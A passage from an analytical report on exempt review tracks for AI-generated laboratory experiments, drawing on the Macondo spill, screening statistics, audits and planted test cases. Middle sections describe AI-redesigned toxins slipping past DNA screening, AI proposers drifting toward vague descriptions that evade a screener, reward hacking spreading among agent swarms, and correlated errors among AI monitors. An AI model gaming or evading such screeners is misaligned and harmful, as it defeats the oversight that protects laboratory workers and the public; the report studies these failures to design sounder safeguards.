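The defence of MMS is that it followed the rules. Alexander concludes that the agency appears to have complied with its own procedure, and that the law does not require analysis of a worst case. No court had ruled on this exclusion. MMS also had only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, although it wrote assessments for plans in other regions under the same deadline. The weakest part of the defence is its reliance on the earlier reviews. Courts had accepted thin analysis of large spills at the leasing stage because they expected a closer look before drilling, but MMS then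 relied on the leasing-stage analysis.

A fuller review may not have prevented the disaster. An assessment might have led to better preparation for a spill, as Lopez argues, without revealing that the blowout preventer would fail. The council did not judge whether the individual reviews were adequate. Macondo is therefore good evidence that a broad category can let a major hazard through unexamined, but weaker evidence that a fuller review would have caught it.

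The government tightened the rules on August 16, 2010, the day of the council's report. Under the Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited* (2010), staff could no longer use exclusions to approve deepwater drilling like the Macondo operation. In October, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement announced a wider review in its *Notice of Intent To Conduct a Review of Categorical Exclusions* (2010). Any plan with highly uncertain effects or unknown risks now needed its own assessment, according to the regulator's *Status of Gulf of Mexico Plans*. Exploration continued, and by January 2017 the regulator had approved 188 of 197 initial exploration plans for water deeper than 500 feet. Companies had withdrawn seven of the others.

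### Exclusions in 2026

Exclusions have recently become easier to use. In February, the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the removal of three of the circumstances that rule out an exclusion, including highly controversial environmental effects. The department kept the circumstance covering "unique or unknown environmental risks". The rule also lets staff combine several exclusions to cover a project made of smaller actions, which could hide a risk that arises only from the combination.

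In April, the Council on Environmental Quality (2026) withdrew its 2010 guidance on exclusions. *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026) replaced it. Federal law now also allows one agency to adopt another's exclusions, which saves work but can spread a badly defined category. In August, the Bureau of Indian Affairs (2026) told staff in *Clarification of Documentation Requirements for Certain Categorical Exclusions* that many exclusions no longer need supporting documents, although staff must still check for extraordinary circumstances. If staff got that check wrong, an auditor would have little to examine.

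Agencies still base exclusions on clean records. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2026) added one in October for winter oil exploration in Alaska's petroleum reserve. It cites 47 assessments over 28 years, none of which found new significant effects, and reports that later checks confirmed those findings. Those checks make the record better evidence than forecasts alone. But even if all 47 cases were independent and harmless, they could not rule out a rate of serious harm as high as 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The exclusion must therefore be justified largely by its other argument, that ice roads and required operating procedures limit the damage.

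Deepwater plans can still get individual review. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Exploration Plan No. N-10267* (2026) covers a BP well in almost 7,000 feet of water and draws on a separate study of catastrophic spills. The bureau finished it 15 days after accepting the plan as complete, though BP had submitted the plan in January, almost five months earlier. At the earlier leasing stage, however, the Interior Department will skip the usual environmental analysis for its next five-year plan, according to E&E News' *Interior skips NEPA analysis for offshore drilling expansion*.

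An experiment committee could make a mistake like MMS's. Suppose it exempts "routine optimisation of protein production" after reviewing hundreds of harmless projects with fluorescent proteins. An AI system could later propose the same procedure for a toxin, and the proposal would still fit the category's name. Limiting the exemption to listed proteins and a maximum volume would exclude the toxin work without requiring anyone to judge what is routine. Similarly, a depth limit of 2,000 feet, about as deep as companies usually drilled in the mid-1980s, would have excluded Macondo from MMS's exemption, but it would also have sent many harmless wells to a heavier review.

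### Unfamiliar proposals

A screener relies on the categories its designers wrote and the examples they built it from, and some proposals fit neither. Suppose a tenth of hazardous proposals are unfamiliar in this sense. A screener that catches every familiar hazard and half of the unfamiliar ones has an overall sensitivity of 95%, the figure in the earlier worked example. If the unfamiliar share rose to 40%, the same screener's sensitivity would fall to 80%.

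AI could raise that share. A model can combine methods from fields whose specialists rarely meet, and it can write genetic sequences that don't derive from any natural one. Its developers may also reward it for novelty. Other systems would lower the share, since a program that tunes a known reaction using a fixed list of reagents may be more predictable than a human scientist.

Nobody appears to have measured how often human and AI laboratory proposals fall outside review categories. The nearest evidence comes from computer science. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. On average, they gave AI ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and human ideas 4.8. An idea can seem novel to a computer scientist and still fit an ordinary safety category, so this is only weak evidence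 that AI proposals fall outside review categories more often than human ones.

There is more direct evidence that screening can fail on unfamiliar AI designs. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern, and the screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. Once the weakness was known, developers could fix much of it, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so it is unknown how many would be working toxins.

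A screener that abstains when it is unsure offers some protection if it recognises unusual cases, but often it may not. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that models' confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy as test data moved further from the training data. A written rule that sends unfamiliar work to the committee has a related problem. At Macondo, the exception for untested deepwater had no effect because MMS did not treat the water as untested.

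### One mistake repeated across many variants

An AI system may submit thousands of versions of one experiment. If they share a feature that the screener misjudges, the screener will probably misjudge them all, much as one FDA decision exempted every surgical stapler from premarket review.

Suppose that 1,000 hazardous proposals arrive and the screener misses 5% on average. The table compares unrelated proposals with families whose members the screener always treats alike:

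| Hazardous proposals | Average number missed | Chance that it misses none | Chance that it misses more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated experiments | 50 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 20 families of 50 variants | 50 | 36% | 7.5% |
| One family of 1,000 variants | 50 | 95% | 5% |

If the experiments were unrelated, the institution would miss about 50 every time and have many chances to notice. If they all belonged to one family, it would usually miss none and occasionally miss all 1,000. A year without errors would then be weak evidence that the next would be free of them. After 14 such families, the chance of at least one complete failure would be just over half.

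Repetition also weakens the statistical guarantees for a screener. If 99 labelled hazards came from only three families, they would provide about as much information as three independent cases. That is far too few to support a 5% limit on misses.

AI systems repeat themselves. When Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Using a second model as a backup may also help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of tests. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. These were general test questions, so the figure for laboratory hazards could be quite different.

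One advantage of shared errors is that a single discovery can expose the whole family. If each of 1,000 variants had a 1% chance of causing a visible accident, the first accident would occur after about 100 runs on average, and the laboratory could then stop the other 900. This works only if the laboratory has recorded which proposals belong together and the harm appears quickly. If an infection takes two weeks to cause symptoms, they could appear too late to stop an automated campaign.

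### Pressure at the boundary

People change their applications, or the facts in them, when they learn where a cut-off lies. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide which households could receive welfare. After local officials learned the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility threshold.

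The Colombian manipulation was deliberate, but an AI system could drift in the same direction without any intent. Suppose it describes hazardous experiments in two styles, detailed and vague, and uses each half the time. The screener misses 5% of the detailed descriptions and 40% of the vague ones, or 22.5% overall. If developers then train the system to imitate its approved proposals, 89% of the hazardous examples it learns from will be vague (40 out of every 45). Its next hazardous proposals would follow that mix, and the screener would miss 36% of them. This could happen even if neither the developers nor the system knew why vague descriptions are approved more often.

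Feedback makes this harder to avoid. A screener that explains its refusals helps an honest proposer fix a dangerous experiment, as when the planner in the catalyst example slowed the addition. But the same explanation shows a proposer which details to leave out to get past the screener. Withholding reasons would protect the screener, but honest proposers would have less help making their designs safer.

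AI agents may also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

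Those agents were not applying for permission to run experiments, so the link to triage is an inference, but it seems reasonable because an approved proposal with a misleading description is much like an accepted cheat. If many agents share a record of past decisions, one such approval could teach all of them to do the same. The result on rejected cheats is more worrying because it suggests that a misleading proposal could set a bad example for other agents even if a screener rejects it. A laboratory could limit this by keeping agents from seeing one another's applications, but the agents would also lose useful lessons about safety.

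### The flagged queue

A human reviewer can still miss a hazard that the screener flags. The earlier finding that misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rare comes from *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Participants looked for tools in cluttered images, a simple version of checking luggage. They missed 16% of the tools when a tenth of the images contained one, and they stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

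The earlier calculation, in which about 37 hazardous proposals ran, applied the 30% miss rate only to the expedited reviewer. About 12% of the proposals that then reached the committee would be hazardous, so the experiment's 16% miss rate is the closest match for the committee. If both rates are applied, about 44 of the 100 hazardous proposals would run. This illustrates how much the effect could matter, but later research gives reasons to expect a smaller effect.

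Some of the misses may be slips, where someone who has pressed "no" hundreds of times presses it once too often and realises immediately. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, used more realistic luggage images and found that many misses remained. A committee member has plenty of time to correct a slip, so only the misses that persist despite the chance to correct them should matter much for experiment review.

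The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary caseload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

None of these studies involved reading documents. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) comes closer. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails carried a cyberattack. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest, so the effect does not depend on pictures. However, deciding about an email takes seconds, while reviewing a protocol may take half an hour.

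Document reviewers might miss hazards because they stop looking too soon or because they demand stronger evidence before calling something dangerous. A checklist that requires a written answer about each hazard should help with the first problem but less with the second, because a reviewer can consider a risk carefully and still dismiss it out of habit.

Protocol review also differs from these experiments in that reviewers fairly often find something to correct, usually in the paperwork, according to the survey by Bell and colleagues. Finding these errors might keep reviewers alert, or it might equally satisfy them that they have done their job. Radiologists, for example, are more likely to overlook a second abnormality after finding one. If the screener flags a minor problem in a dangerous experiment, the reviewer could fix that problem and approve the experiment.

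## How could anyone check that the exempt track is safe?

In the worked example, the screener put 94,910 proposals on the exempt track, and five of them were hazardous. The institution would not know about those five because it examines only the proposals that the screener flags. It sees the 95 hazards the screener caught, so the screener appears to have missed none. To find the missed hazards, someone has to examine cleared proposals, where hazards are so rare that a modest random audit will probably find none.

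### Why the record flatters the screener

Medical researchers call this problem **verification bias**. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, illustrate it with an imaging test for cancer in 500 imaginary patients:

| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
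|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal images had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal ones. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes devised, applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal images had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal images. The rate was an eighth for those with normal images, which implies 50 cancers among all 400. Imaging therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

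The same correction for a screener is

sensitivity = (*F* × *a*) / (*F* × *a* + *C* × *b*),

where *F* is the number of flagged proposals and *C* the number of cleared ones. The shares that experts find hazardous when they examine some of each are *a* and *b*. The formula assumes that nothing except the screener's result affected which proposals the experts examined. If they audited the cleared proposals that colleagues had complained about, *b* would probably be too high.

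The corrected sensitivity is unstable when there are few misses. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise it from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

An experiment screener would be harder still to measure. Suppose it flags 95 of 100 hazards, so its true sensitivity is 95%, and clears about 95,000 proposals. Experts confirm all 95 flagged hazards and audit 1,000 of the cleared proposals at random. If they find no hazards, the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, it is 50%, because one in 1,000 implies about 95 among all the cleared proposals. The audit cannot give the true figure because no result falls between these two.

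### Random audits

If an audit covers *n* of the *C* cleared proposals and *H* of them are hazardous, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*C*)ᴴ. With five hazards among 94,910 proposals:

| Proposals audited | Reading time at half an hour each | Chance of finding a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 hours | 43% |
| 43,000 | 21,500 hours | 95% |

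The institution would have to reread almost half the track to be reasonably sure of finding even one hazard.

A smaller audit that finds no hazardous proposals still sets an upper limit on their share of the exempt track. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when no events occur in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Finding no hazards in an audit of 1,000 proposals therefore shows only that the hazardous share is probably below 0.3%, so the exempt track could still contain up to 285 hazardous proposals. If the screener had missed that many, it would be catching only a quarter of all hazards.

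Even that limit holds only if the auditors recognise every hazard they read. If they recognise 80%, the limit rises to about 356. They also have to make each exemption decision again from the full proposal. The audits of Veterans Affairs research described earlier probably missed wrongful exemptions because the auditors accepted the decisions on file.

Ten clean annual audits of 1,000 proposals each would lower the limit to about 28 hazardous proposals a year, but only if the screener and the proposals stayed the same for a decade. That is unlikely when AI systems both write and screen the proposals.

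Random audits are much better at detecting a large failure than a small one. If the screener cleared a family of 1,000 hazardous variants, an audit of 1,000 proposals would almost certainly include at least one. This reason alone makes a small random audit worth running.

To estimate what share of all violations they caught, the US customs and immigration services picked some travellers at random for intensive inspection and combined the results with those of targeted inspections. But GAO's *Random Inspection Programs* (2001) found that inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing travellers or inspect them thoroughly enough, so the statistics may have been unreliable. A laboratory could avoid the first problem by having software draw the sample. It could reduce the second by mixing audited proposals into the expedited queue, so that reviewers do not know which ones the screener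 has already cleared.

### Sampling where misses are likely

An audit finds more hazards if it concentrates on proposals that the screener almost flagged and on those unlike anything it has seen. Suppose 5,000 of the cleared proposals fit one of these descriptions and contain four of the five hazards. The institution spends 800 of its 1,000 audits on them:

| Group | Cleared | Hazardous | Audited | Weight of each hazard found |
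|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold or unfamiliar | 5,000 | 4 | 800 | 6.25 |
| All others | 89,910 | 1 | 200 | About 450 |

The chance of finding at least one hazard rises from 5% to 50% for the same amount of reading.

The weights prevent the uneven sampling from distorting the estimate. If πᵢ is the chance that the audit includes proposal *i*, then

estimated number of hazards = sum of 1/πᵢ over the hazards found.

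A proposal in the first group has an 800 in 5,000 chance of selection, so each hazard found there counts as 6.25 hazards in the estimate. Over many audits, the estimate would average five. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that sampling by group stays unbiased even when the software that forms the groups is inaccurate, because a person makes the final judgement. Inaccurate grouping only makes the estimate less precise.

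They can make it much less precise, though. Concentrating the audit where misses are expected makes it better at finding those misses but worse at ruling out others. If all five hazards were among the proposals that looked safest, the chance of finding one would fall to about 1%. A clean result would also rule out less than before, because 200 clean audits of the larger group would still allow a hazardous share of up to 1.5%, or about 1,350 proposals.

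Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, suggest a compromise in which the sample is divided among groups in proportion to their size, then riskier-looking cases are favoured within each group. In one test on breast cancer data, favouring such cases across the whole dataset was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Dividing the data into groups first raised the figure to 1.65.

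Pinterest runs a weighted audit every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The software is more likely to select content that is widely viewed and looks risky, but a minimum weight gives everything some chance of selection (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Content with no risk score can receive the day's median score. An experiment audit should probably give a high weight instead to proposals that the screener cannot score, since they may well be unfamiliar.

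### Rereading everything with a second screener

A second AI screener could read all 94,910 cleared proposals and refer the suspicious ones to experts. If it caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless proposals, the experts would have about 4,750 to read. If its mistakes were also unrelated to the first screener's, it would find 4.5 of the five hazards on average. A random audit of 4,750 proposals would have only a 23% chance of finding at least one.

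They probably would be related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers miss the same case as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of 15 models on true-or-false claims, using readings of the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, the second screener would find:

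| Correlation between errors | Of the five missed hazards, found by the second screener |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 0.36 | 2.1 |

In tests where two models judged the same claims, choosing the second from another family barely reduced the number of false claims that both accepted, because the models' accuracy mattered more. The second screener should therefore be accurate as well as from a different family. The two models' errors may be correlated quite differently when they screen for laboratory hazards.

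Adding models to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

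The overlap between two screeners can also be used to estimate how many hazards both missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the screeners find *A* and *B* hazards, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

(*A* + 1)(*B* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies this to two software searches of 2,000 prediction markets. One flagged 49 markets and the other 56, and 30 were on both lists. Together they found 75 different markets. The formula gives a total of about 91, so about 16 were probably on neither list.

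But if the searches tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that this often happens in public health. With a correlation of 0.26, the two experiment screeners would both miss about 2.2 hazards, while the formula would give about 0.2. A low estimate is therefore not enough to show that the screeners missed few hazards.

Experts also have to confirm what the second screener flags because, as Dobi and colleagues warn, false alarms dominate when violations are rare. Even if the second screener wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless proposals, it would raise about 95 false alarms for every four or five real hazards. Subtracting the expected false alarms would not solve this, because an institution that believed the false-alarm rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1% would estimate 16 hazardous proposals instead of five.

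### Planting known hazards

An institution can also write hazardous proposals, submit them as if they were real and count how many the screener clears. If the screener cleared five out of 100, its miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. This estimate is far more precise than one from a random audit of 1,000 proposals, and the experts do not have to search for hazards.

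The crime laboratory in Houston tests its staff in this way, whereas most laboratories tell analysts when they are taking a proficiency test. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that analysts in five of its sections did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test. Analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 blind tests that the laboratory completed between 2015 and 2018.

Planted cases measure performance only on the dangers their writers thought of. A screener could catch all 100 and still miss an AI-designed toxin unlike any of them. Planted cases also cannot show how many real hazards are on the exempt track, since that depends on how many are submitted. A language model might treat planted cases differently if it could recognize them by their wording, so the writers should start from real submissions and change the dangerous details.

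A planted proposal that gets through must not reach the robots, so the laboratory needs a reliable block between approval and execution. It would also need to carefully secure any collection of realistic dangerous protocols.

Someone then has to study the results together. US Customs and Border Protection runs covert tests at land crossings, including attempts to enter with fraudulent documents. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) found that the agency had analyzed the combined results of some kinds of test but not others, such as tests of detection dogs. Without combined analysis, an agency can correct individual failures and overlook a weakness that many sites share.

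### Learning from incidents and near misses

None of these checks reveals what happened in the laboratory. The draft biosafety policy that NIH published in August 2026 would collect some of that information. For incidents that pose a significant risk to human health, an institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours or as soon as it became aware of them, and send a full report within 30 days. The list includes:

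- confirmed or possible infections acquired in a laboratory
- escapes that could endanger the community
- any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, even an equipment failure in which the backup worked
- exposures at level 2 that need treatment specific to the microbe
- breaches of the rules, such as working without approval

Most other incidents at levels 1 and 2 would go to the institution's committee but not to NIH. Most of the work that NIH proposes to delegate to a single reviewer is at these levels, so many incidents that could reveal problems with delegated review would be reported only to the institution. But the institution would have to post its reports online, and NIH would publish an annual summary of incidents. NIH says people can currently get incident reports through the Freedom of Information Act.

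Reports of near misses would go to a new national data centre. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and NIH could not use the reports to punish an institution unless the event had caused an infection or a release into the environment. This should encourage people to report mistakes they might otherwise hide. But the centre would have to remove identifying details, so its data might show that a procedure often goes wrong without showing which committee or screener had approved it. An institution that wants to improve its tiers would need its own record linking every incident and near miss to the proposal, its review track and the screener version.

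Like device recalls, incidents need to be compared with a total, in this case the number of experiments run on the exempt track. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Counting serious accidents is a slow way to check safety, even when everyone reports them. Suppose each of the five hazardous proposals exempted each year has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident. There would then be one accident every two years on average. If the screener got worse and cleared ten hazardous proposals a year, the average would rise to one accident a year. Two or more accidents in the same year would be an unreliable sign of this change, because the chance of that would be only 26% with the worse screener and 8% with the old one.

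Delay makes this worse. If a problem took 2.6 years to surface, the median for the serious device recalls discussed earlier, the laboratory would clear about 247,000 more proposals before learning of it. Near misses are more useful because they are more common and come sooner, but they mostly involve spills, broken equipment and similar failures. They would give little warning if a modified virus had become more transmissible without anyone noticing.

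### What should happen after a finding?

One hazard in a random audit of 1,000 proposals is weak evidence of how many hazardous proposals are on the exempt track. The best estimate would be 95, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about two to 530. The institution should first work out why the screener missed the hazard and search for cleared proposals with the same feature, then decide what to do next based on the cause.

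A review body can move a category to a heavier track if the category is too broad. In January 2021, the FDA's parent department, HHS, exempted seven types of surgical and examination gloves from premarket review. FDA's *Medical Devices; Class I Surgeon's and Patient Examination Gloves* (2021) reversed the exemption that July and gave manufacturers until August 25 to comply. This was much quicker than the two and a half years the FDA took with surgical staplers, perhaps because the agency had consistently held that gloves needed review.

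Moving a category to a lighter track should require more than a lack of reported accidents. The FDA exempted many class II devices in 2017 after considering factors such as whether users would notice a dangerous change before it hurt anyone. In the January 2021 notice, HHS also proposed exempting 84 other device types, including a ventilator for home use, but it took the cruder approach of relying entirely on counts of incident reports. For 50 of the types, it considered only deaths, and one of these had no reported deaths but 52 reports of injuries. HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal three months later in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021). They pointed out that people may not report incidents and that a low count may only mean that few devices are in use.

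Whoever reviews the categories should look for exempt types of experiment that need review, as well as reviewed types that no longer do. US law requires the FDA to identify, at least every five years, device types that no longer need premarket review, but that provision does not require the agency to look for exempt types that do.

**Suspending an exemption** is the right first step when a hazard could be widespread and the cause is still unclear. The Interior Department did this for deepwater drilling after the Macondo spill. An institution can also suspend one proposer, as CBP does in its trusted-trader programme, which gives companies lighter inspection if they meet security standards. The consultancy CT Strategies, summarising a GAO review, reports that 480 participants were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, and that CBP suspended or removed 166 of those participants. CBP's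 incident data were incomplete, so it could have missed others. In April 2026, it gave GAO a plan to check a random sample of its incident records every quarter. An experiment committee would need similar checks before it used a clean record to justify lighter review.

Suspension prevents only future clearances. The institution may also have to recall approvals it has already given, by stopping queued experiments, pausing those in progress and finding any dangerous materials left by finished ones. There appears to be no public example of a committee doing this for a whole batch of experiments because its screener was wrong. Medical-device recalls are the nearest equivalent, and they can be slow. Craven reports that fewer than half of the serious recalls in the study of high-risk devices had ended by July 2025. The researchers recommended that health systems use unique identifiers to track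 each device. A laboratory could similarly label samples and stored organisms with the number of the proposal that produced them.

**Expiry dates** limit the damage from mistakes that nobody finds. The FDA let manufacturers make certain changes to ventilators and other devices without the usual review, but only during the COVID-19 emergency. Under the NIH draft, an institution's assurance that it follows the policy would last up to four years, and NIH could withdraw it sooner. An exempt category for machine-generated experiments could expire after a set number of proposals as well as a set time, since 100,000 proposals might arrive in a year or in a week. After it expired, new proposals would take the expedited track until the committee reviewed the audits, planted cases and incidents and renewed the exemption.
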